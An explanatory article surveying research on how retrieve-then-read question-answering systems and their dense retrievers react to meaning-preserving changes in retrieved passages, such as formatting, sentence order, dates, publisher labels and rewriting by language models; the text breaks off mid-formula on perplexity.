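# Spurious features in retrieved documents and retrieve-then-read question answering

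## How retrieve-then-read question answering works

A retrieve-then-read system answers a question in two stages. First, a program called the retriever searches a collection of documents and returns the few pieces of text that best match the question. Then a language model, called the reader or, in many papers, the generator, receives the question and that text and writes an answer. This approach is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It is appealing because a language model's own knowledge is stored in numerical parameters that are hard to inspect and update, whereas an operator can swap in a newer document collection without retraining anything.

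The drawback of retrieval is that the answer depends on text that somebody else wrote for another purpose. The content of a passage should determine the answer, but the reader's answer sometimes changes when only the passage's format, style, sentence order or source label changes. Researchers call these properties spurious features. The easiest way to see how they affect the answer is to follow a single question from start to finish.

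### One question through the pipeline

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) uses the example question "who owned the millennium falcon before han solo". The correct answer, Lando Calrissian, has to come from a passage in Wikipedia.

Before the system takes questions, its builders split the document collection into passages. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, set a pattern that later papers copied. They took English Wikipedia as of 20 December 2018, removed tables, infoboxes and lists, and split the remaining prose into non-overlapping blocks of 100 words, each with its article's title in front. This produced 21,015,324 passages. A passage can start or stop in the middle of a sentence, but in preliminary trials the fixed-length blocks gave better retrieval and better final answers than natural paragraphs.

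Next comes embedding. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 of them in this system), and a second encoder does the same for the question. Write **q** for the question's vector and **d** for the passage's. The retriever's score is their dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries:

s(q, d) = **q** · **d**

A high score is supposed to mean that the passage bears on the question. The encoders learn this from examples. Each training question comes with one relevant passage d⁺ and several irrelevant passages d⁻, and training reduces the loss

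L = −log [ exp s(q, d⁺) / ( exp s(q, d⁺) + Σ exp s(q, d⁻) ) ]

which shrinks as the relevant passage's score pulls ahead of the rest. Encoders trained this way can match words that share a meaning and no letters. Karpukhin and colleagues give the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", for which the useful passage describes Sauron as a "villain". Keyword search would struggle there. On real search questions, their retriever placed a passage containing the answer among its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25, the standard keyword-matching formula.

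The dot product also lets the builders compute all 21 million passage vectors once and store them in an index, because a passage's vector does not depend on the question. At run time the system embeds only the question and retrieves the k passages with the highest scores. Papers use values of k from five to a hundred.

The system then assembles a prompt. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, write it as

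P = (I, G, Q)

where I is the instruction, G the grounding data (the retrieved text) and Q the question. G can hold many passages or only one. Yang and colleagues retrieve 100 passages for each question but pair each passage with the question separately, which makes it much easier to trace a changed answer to a changed passage.

In the Millennium Falcon example, the instruction, I, is to extract an answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words) from the documents, and to reply "NO-RES" if no document contains the answer. G is a passage stating that Han Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian in a card game. The question, Q, comes last. Yang and colleagues use nearly the same instruction.

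Reading is ordinary text generation. The model produces the answer y one token at a time, each token drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the whole prompt and on the tokens already written:

p(y | P) = ∏ p(yᵢ | P, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The passage enters this formula as a string of tokens, including any markup. In an example from Cuconasu and colleagues, the reader model wrongly answers "Han Solo", even though the retriever had supplied the correct name in the prompt.

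### Where the design came from

The two-part design goes back at least to *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017). Its system, DrQA, used weighted counts of words and word pairs to compare the question with whole Wikipedia articles, and retrieved five. The reader, a recurrent neural network, then marked the start and end of the answer in those articles, so it could only give answers copied from the text.

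DrQA's search component involved no learning. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, showed that a system could learn retrieval and reading together from nothing more than questions paired with answers, after a round of pre-training in which the retriever practised matching sentences to the text around them. The name RAG arrived a year later with Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who put a text-generating model, BART, in the reader's place. One version of their system runs the generator on each retrieved passage separately and then combines the results:

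p(y | q) ≈ Σ p(d | q) p(y | q, d)

The sum runs over the top k passages, and the weights p(d | q) come from the retriever's scores. Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the generator jointly, so the generator learned from the kind of passages its own retriever returns.

Much of the later research drops that joint training. Cuconasu and colleagues take a ready-made retriever, Contriever, and paste its results into the prompt of a general-purpose language model, training neither part. Yang and colleagues do the same in their main experiments. "RAG" therefore has a looser meaning in these papers than it did in 2020, and findings about a prompted reader may not apply to one trained jointly with its retriever.

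The collection has changed too. Yang and colleagues describe current systems as typically relying on commercial search engines such as Bing and Google, so the grounding data now comes from the open web instead of uniform blocks of Wikipedia prose. Some systems also search several times, using what they read in one round to write the next query. The reading step remains. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) still lists retrieval, generation and the integration of retrieved knowledge as the core components, and in a system that searches repeatedly, a language model still conditions on retrieved text in every round, even when it outputs another query.

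### The standard test

Most experiments draw their questions from two datasets. One, Natural Questions, consists of real Google Search queries for which annotators located answers in Wikipedia. Lee and colleagues made an open version of it, called NQ-open. They kept only questions with short answers, dropped answers longer than five tokens, and removed the Wikipedia page that came with each question, so a system has to find its own evidence. A typical question is "What does the zip in zip code stand for?", with the answer "Zone Improvement Plan". Their version has 79,168 training questions and 3,610 test questions. Cuconasu and colleagues use a test set of 2,889, so two papers that report results on NQ-open may not have used the same questions.

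The other dataset, TriviaQA (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), has about 96,000 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. Joshi and colleagues gathered the evidence afterwards, from web searches and from Wikipedia pages on the things each question mentions. Lee and colleagues point out that people who type a query into Google don't know the answer, whereas quiz writers do and tend to leave hints in their questions that make retrieval easier.

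Each question has a list of accepted answers, and scoring compares the system's output with them as strings of characters. The older rule, exact match, requires the whole output to equal an accepted answer after some tidying. For TriviaQA, this usually means converting both strings to lower case, then removing articles, punctuation and duplicate spaces (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020, *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*). Studies of prompted readers mostly use a looser rule, which counts a response as correct if it contains any accepted answer. If the accepted answer is "Lando Calrissian", the response "Lando Calrissian, in a card game" fails exact match but passes the containment rule. Both rules take little compute and give repeatable results, but both can reject a correct answer in unexpected wording. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges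 this problem but keeps the containment rule so that its results stay comparable with earlier ones.

A correct answer does not show that the reader used the passage, since the model may have learned the answer in training. Researchers therefore compare the result with a closed-book test, in which the model gets the question and no retrieved text. Roberts and colleagues introduced the term by analogy with an exam for which the student has to memorise everything beforehand. On Natural Questions, Lewis and colleagues report that the best closed-book model, with 11 billion parameters, scored 36.6% by exact match. Their own retrieval system scored 44.5% with a generator of 400 million parameters. Memory still contributes when retrieval is on. When no retrieved document contained the answer, their system answered 11.8% of those questions correctly, where a reader that can only copy would score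 zero. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested several sizes of a small open model family called nanochat. Every model improved when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, but the relative gain shrank on average as the models grew, because the larger ones had memorised more.

Yang and colleagues use the closed-book test to sort questions into "known", which the reader answers correctly without any text, and "unknown", which it does not. The same question can therefore be known for one model and unknown for another. They call a passage a "golden document" if it contains an accepted answer string and a "noise document" if it contains none. Cuconasu and colleagues use "gold" more narrowly, for the one passage that the original Natural Questions annotators marked. They call other passages that contain the answer "relevant". Passages without the answer are "distracting" if they resemble the question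 and "random" if they do not.

The string-based definition of a golden document is convenient, but it sometimes admits passages that don't answer the question. Lee and colleagues give the example "How many districts are in the state of Alabama?", whose answer is "seven". A passage explaining that Alabama is one of seven states with a certain tax on food contains the string but is useless. Joshi and colleagues measured how often the evidence answers the question in TriviaQA, where every evidence document contains the answer string. It did so in 79.7% of cases for Wikipedia and 75.4% for the web. Those documents averaged almost 2,900 words, so the rate for 100-word passages could well be different.

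Before any passage was edited, the accuracy of Mistral-7B-Instruct varied with both labels. In one portion of Yang and colleagues' data, the model answered about 73% of cases correctly when the question was known and the document golden, and about 56% when the question was unknown and the document golden. When the question was known but the document was noise, it answered only about 11% correctly, although it had answered all of those questions correctly from memory. The instruction to reply "NO-RES" when the document lacks the answer probably explains most of that drop. A reader under this prompt relies very heavily on the passage, as the designers intended.

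### Noise in meaning, changes of form, and reworded questions

Retrieved text can be bad in ways that have nothing to do with its form. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, sort the possibilities into seven types of noise. They then gave models a golden passage together with one type of noise and measured accuracy over seven question sets. (The seventh type, prior noise, needed a test of its own.)

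| Noise type | What it consists of | Llama3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (golden passage only) | – | 86.6% | 86.5% |
| Counterfactual | False statements, such as fake news or outdated facts | 45.6% | 34.0% |
| Supportive | Text close to the topic that lacks the answer | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| Semantic | Off-topic text | 88.7% | 86.6% |
| Illegal sentence | Random words that form no sentence | 89.9% | 88.1% |
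| Datatype | Links or code mixed into the text | 86.9% | 88.1% |
| Orthographic | Misspellings and stretched words | 84.0% | 83.8% |
| Prior | A false assumption in the question | separate test | separate test |

False statements lower accuracy greatly, while nothing else in the table changes it by more than about three points in either direction. The test format probably enlarges this difference. Wu and colleagues used multiple choice instead of string matching, and two of the four options were false answers, so a model misled by a false passage had a wrong option to choose. These percentages are not comparable with NQ-open scores.

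Yang and colleagues use the term explicit noise for retrieved content that changes the meaning of the grounding data. Counterfactual, supportive and semantic noise clearly fit this definition, and random words fit well enough as irrelevant content. Misspellings and stray links are borderline, because a passage that spells Calrissian as "Calrisian" still makes the same claim about who owned the ship. Prior noise doesn't fit the definition because it is not a property of retrieved text.

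Changing a passage's form doesn't change its claim. Someone could wrap the Millennium Falcon passage in HTML tags, reverse the order of its sentences, rewrite it in simpler words or label it as coming from Twitter, and it would still contain the claim that Han Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian. A reader that changes its answer after such an edit has responded to something other than the passage's content. A wrong answer caused by explicit noise doesn't support the same conclusion, because a model that repeats a false claim from a passage may have read the passage correctly.

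Rewording the user's question changes Q, and it can also change G, because the retriever may return different passages for the new wording. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) varied the formality, readability, politeness and grammar of questions. They found relative drops of up to 40.41% in retrieval recall (for less formal wording) and up to 38.86% in answer matches (for grammatical errors). To isolate the effect of a passage's form, an experimenter has to hold I and Q fixed and edit only G.

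## What counts as a spurious feature in a retrieved passage

Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chemistry question, "The atomic number of indium which belongs to 5th period is". The retriever finds a Wikipedia passage titled "Period 5 element", which includes the words "49 In Indium Post-transition metal". When the passage is formatted as JSON, which puts labelled fields in quotation marks and braces, the reader correctly answers 49. When the same words are formatted as Markdown, with a hash sign before the title, or as YAML, with plain labels for the title and text, the reader answers 59.

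The reader's answer, 59, is the atomic number of praseodymium, which is in period 6. Period 5 runs from 37 to 54, so the reader is very unlikely to have copied its answer from the wrong line of the passage. The passage is awkward, though, because it is a table flattened into running text. Atomic number, symbol, name, type and electron configuration follow one another, with no columns to show which number goes with which element. Indium's symbol looks like the English word "In". The flattening also removed the superscripts from the electron configurations, so those of indium and xenon are now identical. A reader might be more reliable on ordinary prose, and a single example can't show how often the problem occurs.

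It does make the definition concrete. Yang and colleagues call the meaning of the grounding data its causal features, and they call any feature that can vary without affecting the meaning spurious. Write g for an edit that changes such a feature, and R for the reader. A reader that ignores spurious features satisfies

R(I, G, Q) = R(I, g(G), Q) for every meaning-preserving edit g

The same instruction and question should get the same answer before and after the edit. The experiments test a weaker condition. They use a fixed list of edits and compare only whether the two answers are correct, so a reader that answered 59 for one version and 54 for the other would count as consistent if both answers were wrong.

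In an appendix, Yang and colleagues write that causal features directly affect the model's output, while spurious ones merely correlate with it. Taken literally, this definition would make format a causal feature, because changing the indium passage from JSON to Markdown changed the output. The definition makes sense if "causal" refers to an effect on the correct answer instead, since Markdown can change the model's answer but not indium's atomic number.

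### From training data to prompt formatting

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights, which go together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely, often for a pattern that helps a model on its training data but fails elsewhere. The standard example is an image classifier that learns from photographs of cows on grass and camels in deserts, and then labels a cow on sand as a camel.

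Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, works through a text version. Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. In a simplified form of his model, the share of pizza reviews that are positive is

P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α) / 2

where α, a number between −1 and 1, sets how closely the dish and the verdict go together. At α = 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews are positive, and a classifier can do well by treating "pizza" as a compliment. But if someone changes "the pizza was amazing" to "the sushi was amazing", the sentence is still positive. Eisenstein describes this by saying that the verdict is counterfactually invariant to the dish.

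A feature can also affect the correct answer without being correlated with it. If reviewers use "was" and "wasn't" equally often in positive and negative reviews, "wasn't" predicts nothing by itself, yet replacing "was" with "wasn't" in a sentence reverses the verdict. Correlations alone therefore can't identify spurious features. Identifying them requires knowing what would happen to the correct answer if the feature changed, and Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without such knowledge of the subject.

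Yang and colleagues keep the counterfactual part of this idea but not the part about training data. They need to show only that the answer changes when the JSON does, not that JSON accompanied correct answers during training. This makes the effect harder to predict. A classifier that has learned to associate grass with cows makes errors in a known direction, but the definition doesn't specify whether JSON will help or hurt.

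The looser usage comes from research on prompts. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied the template around a task, such as "Passage: … || Answer: …". They wrote a grammar that varies the separators, spacing, capitalisation and list numbering but not the wording of the labels, so it is hard to argue that two templates mean different things. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they sampled ten templates and computed the spread, the accuracy of the best template minus that of the worst.

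The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest reported gap, 76 points, came from LLaMA-2-13B. This often-quoted figure is an extreme case from a 2024 conference paper that tested models now several generations old. The finding that templates have no fixed quality may be more useful. A template that suited one model often did not suit another. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points under one template, changing the template reversed their order by at least two points about 14% of the time.

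Later studies disagree about how much of this sensitivity is real. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 templates and attributed much of the reported sensitivity to scoring by rigid answer matching or by the probability a model assigns to each option. Sclar and colleagues used the probability method for their main results. *Brittlebench* (2026), however, reports that the strongest models are still sensitive to their prompts in much the same way as smaller open models.

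Yang and colleagues point out a further difference for retrieve-then-read systems. A developer writes the prompt template and can replace a bad one, but the formatting of a passage comes from whoever published it and may differ for every question.

### The five families

Yang and colleagues group the edits into five families with 13 subtypes. The examples below apply them to a passage about the Millennium Falcon containing the sentence "Han Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian in a card game."

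| Family | Subtype | What the edit does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Simple | Uses short sentences and basic words | "Han Solo got the ship from Lando Calrissian. He won it at cards." |
| Style | Complex | Uses long sentences and a formal, academic tone | "Solo acquired the vessel from Lando Calrissian by prevailing in a game of cards." |
| Source | LLM-generated | Has a powerful language model paraphrase the passage | "In a card game, Han Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian." |
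| Source | Self-generated | Has the reader model paraphrase the passage | "Lando Calrissian lost the ship to Han Solo in a card game." |
| Logic | Reverse | Puts the sentences in reverse order | 1, 2, 3 becomes 3, 2, 1 |
| Logic | Random | Shuffles the sentences | 1, 2, 3 becomes 2, 3, 1 |
| Logic | LLM-ranked | Uses the order a language model prefers | 1, 2, 3 becomes 1, 3, 2 |
| Format | JSON | Adds braces, quotation marks and field names | `{"title": "Millennium Falcon", "text": "Han Solo won…"}` |
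| Format | HTML | Adds web-page tags | `<body>Han Solo won…</body>` |
| Format | YAML | Adds plain labels | `Title: Millennium Falcon`, then `Text: Han Solo won…` |
| Format | Markdown | Turns the title into a heading | `# Millennium Falcon`, then the text |
| Metadata | Timestamp | Adds a date before or after the end of the model's training data | A date tag in the page header |
| Metadata | Data source | Adds an invented Wikipedia or Twitter link | A link in the page header |

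Most of these correspond to something that happens in practice. Web pages use HTML, and although many systems convert it to plain text first, some designers keep the tags because the conversion loses structure. Systems also split documents into pieces and may return the pieces out of order. The logic edits imitate this at the sentence level. Search engines often include dates and addresses with their results.

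"Source" here means whether a person or a language model wrote the words, while "data source", under metadata, means the site that published them. The families overlap because Llama-3.1-70B writes the simple and complex versions as well as the LLM-generated paraphrases, so a style edit always changes the author too. If an answer changes after simplification, either the easier vocabulary or the machine's phrasing could be responsible.

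Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the list is incomplete. It omits typing errors, for instance, and edits that change only the length of a passage. The software tool *perturber* (Tran, 2026) offers 68 edits in 11 families, including misspellings, doubled spaces and different styles of quotation mark.

### Edits that change more than the form

The invariance condition covers only edits that preserve meaning, and it is not always obvious which edits do. Tran tested this by asking a language model whether texts meant the same before and after each edit. Formatting edits passed every time. Word-level edits, such as typos, synonyms and dropped words, passed 74% of the time, and edits that Tran had already classed as changing the content passed 15% of the time. The model may make mistakes as a judge. It accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of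 France" as equivalent, although Tran prints only the opening words.

Changing the order of sentences looks harmless because every word survives. Consider this passage:

"Lando Calrissian owned the Falcon. He lost it at cards. Han Solo was the winner."

Reversed, it becomes:

"Han Solo was the winner. He lost it at cards. Lando Calrissian owned the Falcon."

"He" now seems to refer to Han Solo, so a sensible person could conclude that Calrissian got the ship after Solo instead of before him. A reader model that changes its answer here is responding appropriately to the passage's apparent meaning. Yang and colleagues use a language model to filter out pairs with different meanings, but a model trained on text about the plot of *Star Wars* might fail to remove this pair.

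Simplification carries a different risk, that of removing a qualification along with the ambiguity. The instructions for the simple style call for short sentences and clear language without ambiguous expressions, so a model that follows them could turn "By most accounts, Han Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian" into "Han Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian". A reader could still learn the previous owner's name from the second version, but could no longer tell whether the story is certain.

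Even format can carry meaning. The columns of a table show which number belongs to which element, so flattening the periodic table into text removed information. The JSON, Markdown and YAML versions of the indium passage all contain the same flattened text, so the choice among them is spurious, even though the earlier flattening was not.

These cases suggest a definition that includes the question. Let A(I, G, Q) be the answer that a careful person would give from the passage, following the instruction. For that instruction and question, the edit g changes only spurious features if

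A(I, G, Q) = A(I, g(G), Q)

The reader has a robustness problem if R changes while A stays the same. This criterion is more permissive than requiring the whole passage to keep its meaning, because an edit can damage a sentence that is irrelevant to the question. Yang and colleagues use both kinds of check. Their filter compares whole passages, and a second test confirms that the accepted answer string is still there.

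### Whether a date should matter

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a way to sort the remaining cases. They note that researchers call two different kinds of feature "spurious". One kind, like the director's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", has no effect on whether the review is positive. The other kind, like the word "not", is something a model must consider but shouldn't rely on alone.

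They tell these apart using the probability of necessity, which is the chance that an example's correct label would change if the feature had a different value and everything else stayed the same. It is close to zero for the director's name and high for "not". A model should be invariant to a feature only when this probability is low. Joshi, Pan and He emphasise that the probability varies between examples, so a feature that is irrelevant in one example can be essential in another.

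Whether a passage's date is a spurious feature depends on the question. The date is irrelevant to a question about the atomic number of indium. But for a question that begins "who is the current", a passage from 2009 and an identical one from last week support different levels of confidence, and perhaps different answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that timestamps may be causal in time-sensitive tasks, but add that Natural Questions generally contains no time-sensitive questions.

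The word "generally" is needed there. Zhang and Choi (2021) estimated in *SituatedQA* that roughly 16.5% of the questions in NQ-open have answers that depend on when or where someone asks them. If the 1,000 questions that Yang and colleagues selected resemble the full dataset, about 165 of them would have such answers, though some would depend on place and not on time. However, the selection was not a plain random sample, since half of the questions had to be answerable from the model's memory.

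Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the instruction. Yang and colleagues instruct the model to extract an answer from the document, so the right response to a "who is the current" question may well be the name in the passage, however old the passage is. A user who asked the same question without that instruction would want to know that the passage was many years old.

Some systems use dates deliberately. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) describes one that adds age to the retrieval score when a question implies that the user wants recent information:

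score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age in days / 14)

The weights and the 14-day half-life are default settings. The newest passage in the collection gets 0.30 from the second term, and one that is two weeks older gets 0.15. To get the same total score, the older passage needs a similarity about 0.21 higher. For a question about a past date, the system excludes everything published after that date.

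*TimelyRAG* (2026) distinguishes the date a document entered the database from the dates of the events it mentions. An event date is part of what the passage says, so it wouldn't count as spurious. An insertion date is weaker evidence of how current a claim is, because a newly added document can contain an old claim.

*Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses synthetic documents in which the date is the only sign that the information is out of date. The prompt for writing these documents forbids phrases such as "back in" and "previously". A reader that satisfied the invariance condition for dates would fail this test because it could not tell an old document from a current one.

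Sensitivity to dates isn't always sensible. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, put made-up publication dates in front of passages and had seven language models rank them by relevance. All seven promoted the passages with recent dates, moving the average year of the top ten forward by as much as 4.78 years and single passages by up to 95 places. The effect was smaller in the larger models. When the answer to a query doesn't change over time, a recent date is no reason to prefer a passage, so adding one meets the definition of a spurious change. For a question about this week's news, the same preference might be appropriate.

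### Publishers and what the user asked for

A publisher's name is harder to classify, because it can be evidence about which claim to believe. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) gives the example of a search on whether drinking water with meals interferes with digestion. The search returns a Mayo Clinic page stating that it does not and several lifestyle blogs claiming that it does.

Yao and colleagues define a source's authority as a property of the publisher, independent of any one document's content. That makes it semantic-agnostic, so it would be spurious under Yang and colleagues' definition. Yet a person who ignored it would be more likely to get the digestion question wrong. The definition equates "not part of the meaning" with "irrelevant to the right answer", but a publisher's authority can be relevant to the answer without being part of the meaning.

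Yao and colleagues tested whether authority helps in practice, using 120 yes/no questions with ten web documents each. Keeping the documents that a language model judged most authoritative improved the answers markedly compared with choosing documents by relevance. This result shows that a publisher's name can help, but not how often, because they had picked topics such as medicine and current affairs, where unreliable pages are common. Models can also use the name badly. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster (2026) found that models preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media when the sources conflicted, but that repeating the less credible claim could reverse the preference.

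Yang and colleagues' reader model is given only one passage at a time, so no second source can contradict it. This makes it more reasonable to call the Wikipedia or Twitter label spurious. But the passage can still contradict what the model learned in training, and the publisher would then be relevant to deciding which to trust.

Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, arrive at a similar condition from another direction. Their task is to recommend one academic paper from a list of ten. They divide each paper into content C, meaning its title and abstract, and metadata M, which covers the authors, their citation records and institutions, the venue and the number of citations. In slightly simplified notation, the authority bias of a model φ is

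Bias(φ) = Pr[ φ(q, (C, M), I) ≠ φ(q, (C, M′), I) ]

where the probability is over research queries q, and M′ is the altered metadata. The structure is the same as before, with the instruction, query and content fixed and only the surrounding information changed. The invariance condition demands that the answer never change, and this formula gives the rate at which it does.

Unlike the other definition, the one from Jinadu and colleagues depends on what the user asked for. Sensitivity to metadata counts as bias because the user asked for papers relevant in content. If the user had explicitly asked for highly cited work, they write, the same behaviour would not be bias.

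Their experiment shows that a request can be hard to interpret. The neutral instruction asks for the paper that "best addresses the query". Somebody who types that may want the closest match to a topic, or may prefer a peer-reviewed paper to an unreviewed one when both seem to fit, which would make the venue reasonable to consider. The strictest instruction, to judge solely by the abstract, removes this ambiguity. A recommendation that changes with the metadata is plainly a failure under the strictest instruction, but debatable under the neutral one.

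This dependence on purpose also appears elsewhere in machine learning. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. Papers called a correlation spurious because it would not carry over to new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), was harmful (28%), or was something a human would not use (18%), and some gave more than one reason. These reasons can conflict when a model relies on a publisher's name. People often use publishers' names to decide what to believe, so the model is doing what a human would do, but if it always favours famous institutions, it may bury good work by unknown authors. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what a developer or user intends, and is rarely a property of the data alone.

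## Why retrieve-then-read pipelines are exposed

A fan site's page about the Millennium Falcon might have a heading, a menu, a date, a table of specifications and, near the bottom, the sentence "Han Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian in a card game." Before a reader model can use that sentence, software must extract the text from the page (parsing), cut it into passages (chunking), turn each passage into a vector (indexing), rank the passages against a question, and paste the top-ranked ones into a prompt. Each step either changes the form of the text or makes some forms more likely than others to reach the reader model.

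### From web page to vector

Parsing removes most of the page's HTML, and what remains depends on the parser. One parser might discard the menu, while another leaves "Home | Ships | Characters" at the top of the text. The specifications table loses its columns, as the periodic table did in the indium example. If designers keep the HTML to avoid this loss, the reader also receives the tags.

Chunking then determines which sentences stay together. With the 100-word blocks that Karpukhin and colleagues used, one passage might begin "He won it in a card game" while the name "Han Solo" appears at the end of the previous passage. Moving every boundary ten words earlier could shift the answer from the end of one passage to the start of the next without changing the page's text. Each block starts with the page title, so even passages from far down the page open with the name of their subject.

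Indexing compresses each passage into one vector of fixed size, and this makes length matter. Some encoders, including Contriever, average the vectors of the passage's tokens. If **t**ᵢ is the vector of token i and n is the number of tokens, the retriever's score is

s(q, d) = **q** · (1/n) Σ **t**ᵢ = (1/n) Σ **q** · **t**ᵢ

Suppose a passage's score is the average of its tokens' contributions, and the 20 tokens that state the answer contribute 1 each while all others contribute 0. A passage of only those 20 tokens scores 1, and a 100-token passage that contains them scores 0.2. Real encoders are more complex because each token's vector also depends on the tokens around it, and many retrievers use the vector of one special token instead of an average. But Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* that both designs let unrelated text dilute the useful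 evidence.

### Short passages, early mentions and exact spellings

Fayyaz and colleagues measured how strongly features like these affect retrieval scores. They started from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked individual facts, and turned the facts into questions such as "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?" For each test they built 250 pairs of documents designed to differ in one respect:

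- Brevity: the sentence with the answer on its own, against the same sentence followed by other sentences from the article.
- Position: the sentence with the answer at the beginning, against the same sentence at the end.
- Literal match: a document that spells a name as the question does ("Seyhun"), against one with a variant spelling ("Seyhoun").
- Repetition: the sentence with the answer plus two more that name the subject, against the same sentence plus two that don't.

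Both documents in every pair contain the answer. The retrievers still gave higher scores to the short document, the early answer, the matching name and the repeated subject. (If this holds for passages in general, the title that Karpukhin and colleagues put in front of each block probably raises its score.) To express the strength of a preference, Fayyaz and colleagues used the t-statistic, the average difference in score divided by its standard error:

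t = mean[ s(q, d₁) − s(q, d₂) ] / SE

With 250 pairs, a t-statistic beyond about ±1.97 is statistically significant. Dragon+, one of the strongest retrievers tested, reached 16.62 in the literal-match test, so its preference was very consistent. But the t-statistic doesn't measure how large the preference is or how many places a passage would lose in a search over millions of others.

They then combined several features in one test. One document named the subject twice and added a sentence about it that lacked the answer. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. Eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs. The test was lopsided, since eight of the nine sentences in the document with the answer were off-topic, and few real pages look like that. The closest real case may be a long page that mentions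 a fact in passing.

These preferences can also help false information reach the reader. When Fayyaz and colleagues added a sentence with an invented wrong answer to the first document, the retrievers ranked that document above the one with the right answer every time. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of questions correctly when given the document with the right answer. When given the document with the wrong answer, it performed 34% worse than with no document. The false sentence is explicit noise, but it reached the reader because of the superficial features of the surrounding document.

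The preference for early answers seems to come largely from training data. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, took eight language models with different architectures and trained each one as a retriever four times. In three of the runs, the answers to the training questions were always in the first, the middle or the last third of a document, and in the fourth run they were spread evenly. Each run used about 41,000 examples with the same mix of document lengths. All eight models retrieved best when the answer was near the position emphasised in training. Yu and colleagues summarise the effect with a position sensitivity index:

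PSI = 1 − (score at the worst position / score at the best position)

For BERT-base on one benchmark, the index was 0.28 after training on early answers, 0.53 after training on late ones and 0.14 after balanced training. Balanced training reduced the index by 56% to 87% across the position benchmarks. The questions were synthetic and the models had at most 1.1 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger retrievers.

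The position of relevant text is far from balanced in ordinary training data. News articles put the main facts first, and relevant text also tends to come early in MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that annotators marked as relevant. Many dense retrievers are trained on MS MARCO, so a page that opens with background and leaves the answer until last is at a disadvantage, however accurate it is.

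### Text rewritten by language models

Many dense retrievers also rank text rewritten by a language model above the human original. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, named this "source bias". They had Llama 2 rewrite every passage in two collections, 5,183 scientific abstracts (SciFact) and 109,739 Wikipedia texts from Natural Questions. The prompt asked for a rewrite and didn't include the search queries. They then mixed the originals with the rewrites and scored each kind separately within the same ranking.

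The table gives results for SciFact at rank one. Each score is in effect the percentage of queries for which a relevant passage of that kind came first. The last column is the difference between the two scores divided by their average, so a negative number means rewrites ranked higher.

| Ranking method | Human originals | Llama 2 rewrites | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (word matching) | 22.0 | 17.0 | +25.6% |
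| BM25 (word matching) | 26.7 | 21.0 | +23.9% |
| ANCE (dense) | 15.3 | 24.7 | −47.0% |
| TAS-B (dense) | 20.0 | 31.7 | −45.3% |
| Contriever, trained on MS MARCO (dense) | 24.0 | 31.0 | −25.5% |
| BM25, then the monoT5 reranker | 19.7 | 39.7 | −67.3% |

The rewrites seem to have been no more relevant than the originals. Human judges compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which text was which, and the majority verdict was "equally relevant" for all of the SciFact pairs and 98% of the others. The judges were the researchers and their colleagues, and 50 pairs is a small sample. But the retrievers also did about equally well when they searched only the originals or only the rewrites, and the gap appeared when they searched both together.

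The gap also narrows further down the list. For Contriever on SciFact, it shrinks from −25.5% at rank one to −5.5% over the top five. Source bias may change which version a reader gets if it receives only the first passage, but a reader that receives five will often get both versions.

Dai and colleagues suspected that the cause was perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a passage of n tokens,

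PPL = exp[ −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | context) ]

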